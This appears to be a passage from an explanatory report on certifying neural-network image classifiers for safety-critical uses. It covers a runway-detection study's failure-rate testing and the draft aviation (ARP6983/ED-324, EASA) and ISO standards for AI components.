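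The developers first list what each part of the aircraft does and how bad its failure would be. In the paper's illustrative analysis, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches. Failing to detect a runway is a major failure, which gives DAL C and a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. Besides the camera, the aircraft has satellite navigation and a radio landing system to guide it.

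Even this limit may be too loose. The paper reproduces a standard table of assurance levels that allows a major failure at most once in 100,000 flight hours, which is ten times stricter than this limit if there is one approach per flight hour.

Next, the developers describe the conditions in which the detector will work and how often each occurs. To keep the example simple, Durand and colleagues use only the distance to the runway, up to four nautical miles, and the angle of descent. They assume that most descents are close to the usual 3 degrees.

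Testing a safety claim also requires images that the developers haven't used. A separate certification team keeps the test set, and no landing contributes images to both training and testing. The test set has 3,488 images from only nine flights. If each flight has one approach, nine successes would support a 95% upper confidence limit of 28% on the failure rate per approach, the same limit that nine correctly classified stop signs would support. Even if the correlation between results from the same flight were only 0.1, the images would be equivalent to about 88 independent ones.

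The training set includes every runway the company plans to use, which Durand and colleagues call "healthy" overfitting. This is reasonable for an airline with fixed destinations, but the result provides little evidence of how the network would perform on a runway outside the training set.

Durand and colleagues estimate the failure rate with few tests by using a program that selects simulated images. After each round, the program fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts where the detector will fail. It then chooses new images that should help locate the boundary between success and failure. Finally, it weights the predicted failures by how often an aircraft meets those conditions.

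The researchers stopped after 33 rounds to show what developers can do when a detector misses its target. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit of 10⁻⁴. They suggest switching the detector on only within two nautical miles, which in their example brings the probability below the limit. The developers could also improve the network, but the certification team should tell them only the general kind of failure, because the test would no longer be independent if they trained on the failed test images.

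The estimate needs far fewer tests than the 3/p rule because it assumes that the surrogate is right between the tested points. This is plausible if the detector simply gets worse with distance. But the estimate would not reveal a runway that the CNN misses because of a particular pattern of tyre marks, since neither distance nor angle describes such marks.

The estimate also differs from the probability in the requirement. The program treats distance as a random value, but every approach passes through a range of distances. If the detector always fails at three miles, it fails at some point on nearly every approach that starts farther away. The developers would have to define a failed approach, such as one where the system has no runway position for five seconds, and count those approaches.

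Direct testing is possible at this level. The company's cargo airline operated more than 400 flights a week, so cameras on all of them could record 30,000 approaches in about a year and a half. To support the limit of one in a billion for the pitch angle, the same fleet would have to fly for about 144,000 years.

### What the aviation documents ask for

Dmitriev and colleagues showed that the existing software standard allows some learned components at DAL D. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint document from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, is meant to extend this to DAL C. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group had previously aimed for June, and the first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments.

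SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still carry out a hazard analysis, and they can't use this edition if the learned component needs an assurance level above C. They treat the network and the data processing it needs as one unit with its own performance and data requirements. Other software still follows the existing standard.

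In a hybrid sign classifier, the CNN would therefore follow the new document, and a programmed octagon check would follow the old one. The cap applies to the component's own level, so a more critical function might still include a CNN if its designers could justify a lower level for the CNN, as the runway sign reader's designers did with two networks and a monitor. Designers taking this approach would have to persuade the authority that their monitor is good enough.

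The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. Developers have to show that their data represent those conditions, test robustness, link the results to the safety assessment and monitor the system in service. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person needs a realistic task, training and a way to override the system.

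EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, including those that act automatically under human oversight. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

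EASA's first proposal covers machine learning with and without labelled data. EASA will add knowledge-based and hybrid AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A CNN with weighted logical rules would probably belong to that later group, but a CNN with an ordinary programmed check may not, because the check isn't AI.

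EASA's technical guidance is further along than its rules. The second issue of its concept paper dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. Comments were due by 12 August, so developers can use the draft to prepare but can't treat it as final.

### Standards for road vehicles and other machines

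ISO/IEC TR 5469, which *Science of Safe AI* lists among the relevant safety standards, dates from 2024 and covers functional safety and AI systems in general. It is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a developer can use it to build an argument for a CNN with a conventional supervisor but can't claim compliance with it as proof of safety. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements. Developers should check its current status with ISO before relying on it.

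For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 also dates from 2024. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as covering safety over the whole life of an AI system, from development to deployment. A car maker therefore has to keep collecting evidence after the CNN passes its tests. The SAE document deals only with checking and testing during development and has no mandatory requirements.

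### Has anyone approved a hybrid image classifier?

None of the studies or official documents discussed here reports that an authority has approved a hybrid image classifier for a safety-critical task. Such an approval may exist, since the details of approvals aren't always made public. The runway sign reader is "certifiable" only in its designers' judgement. Durand and colleagues came closer to an approval. They wrote in 2023 that their work was supporting the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, but that process was still under way, and the runway detector would have been only a small part of the aircraft.

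Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI supports many airline operations, but so far only as decision support. For more critical uses, manufacturers must also show how a network behaves in rare weather, with incomplete sensor data and during equipment failures. These situations are hard to test in large numbers because they seldom occur. If heavy snow affects one approach in 1,000, a random sample of 30,000 approaches contains about 30 in snow. Even if the network succeeds on all of them, its failure rate in snow could still be almost 10%.
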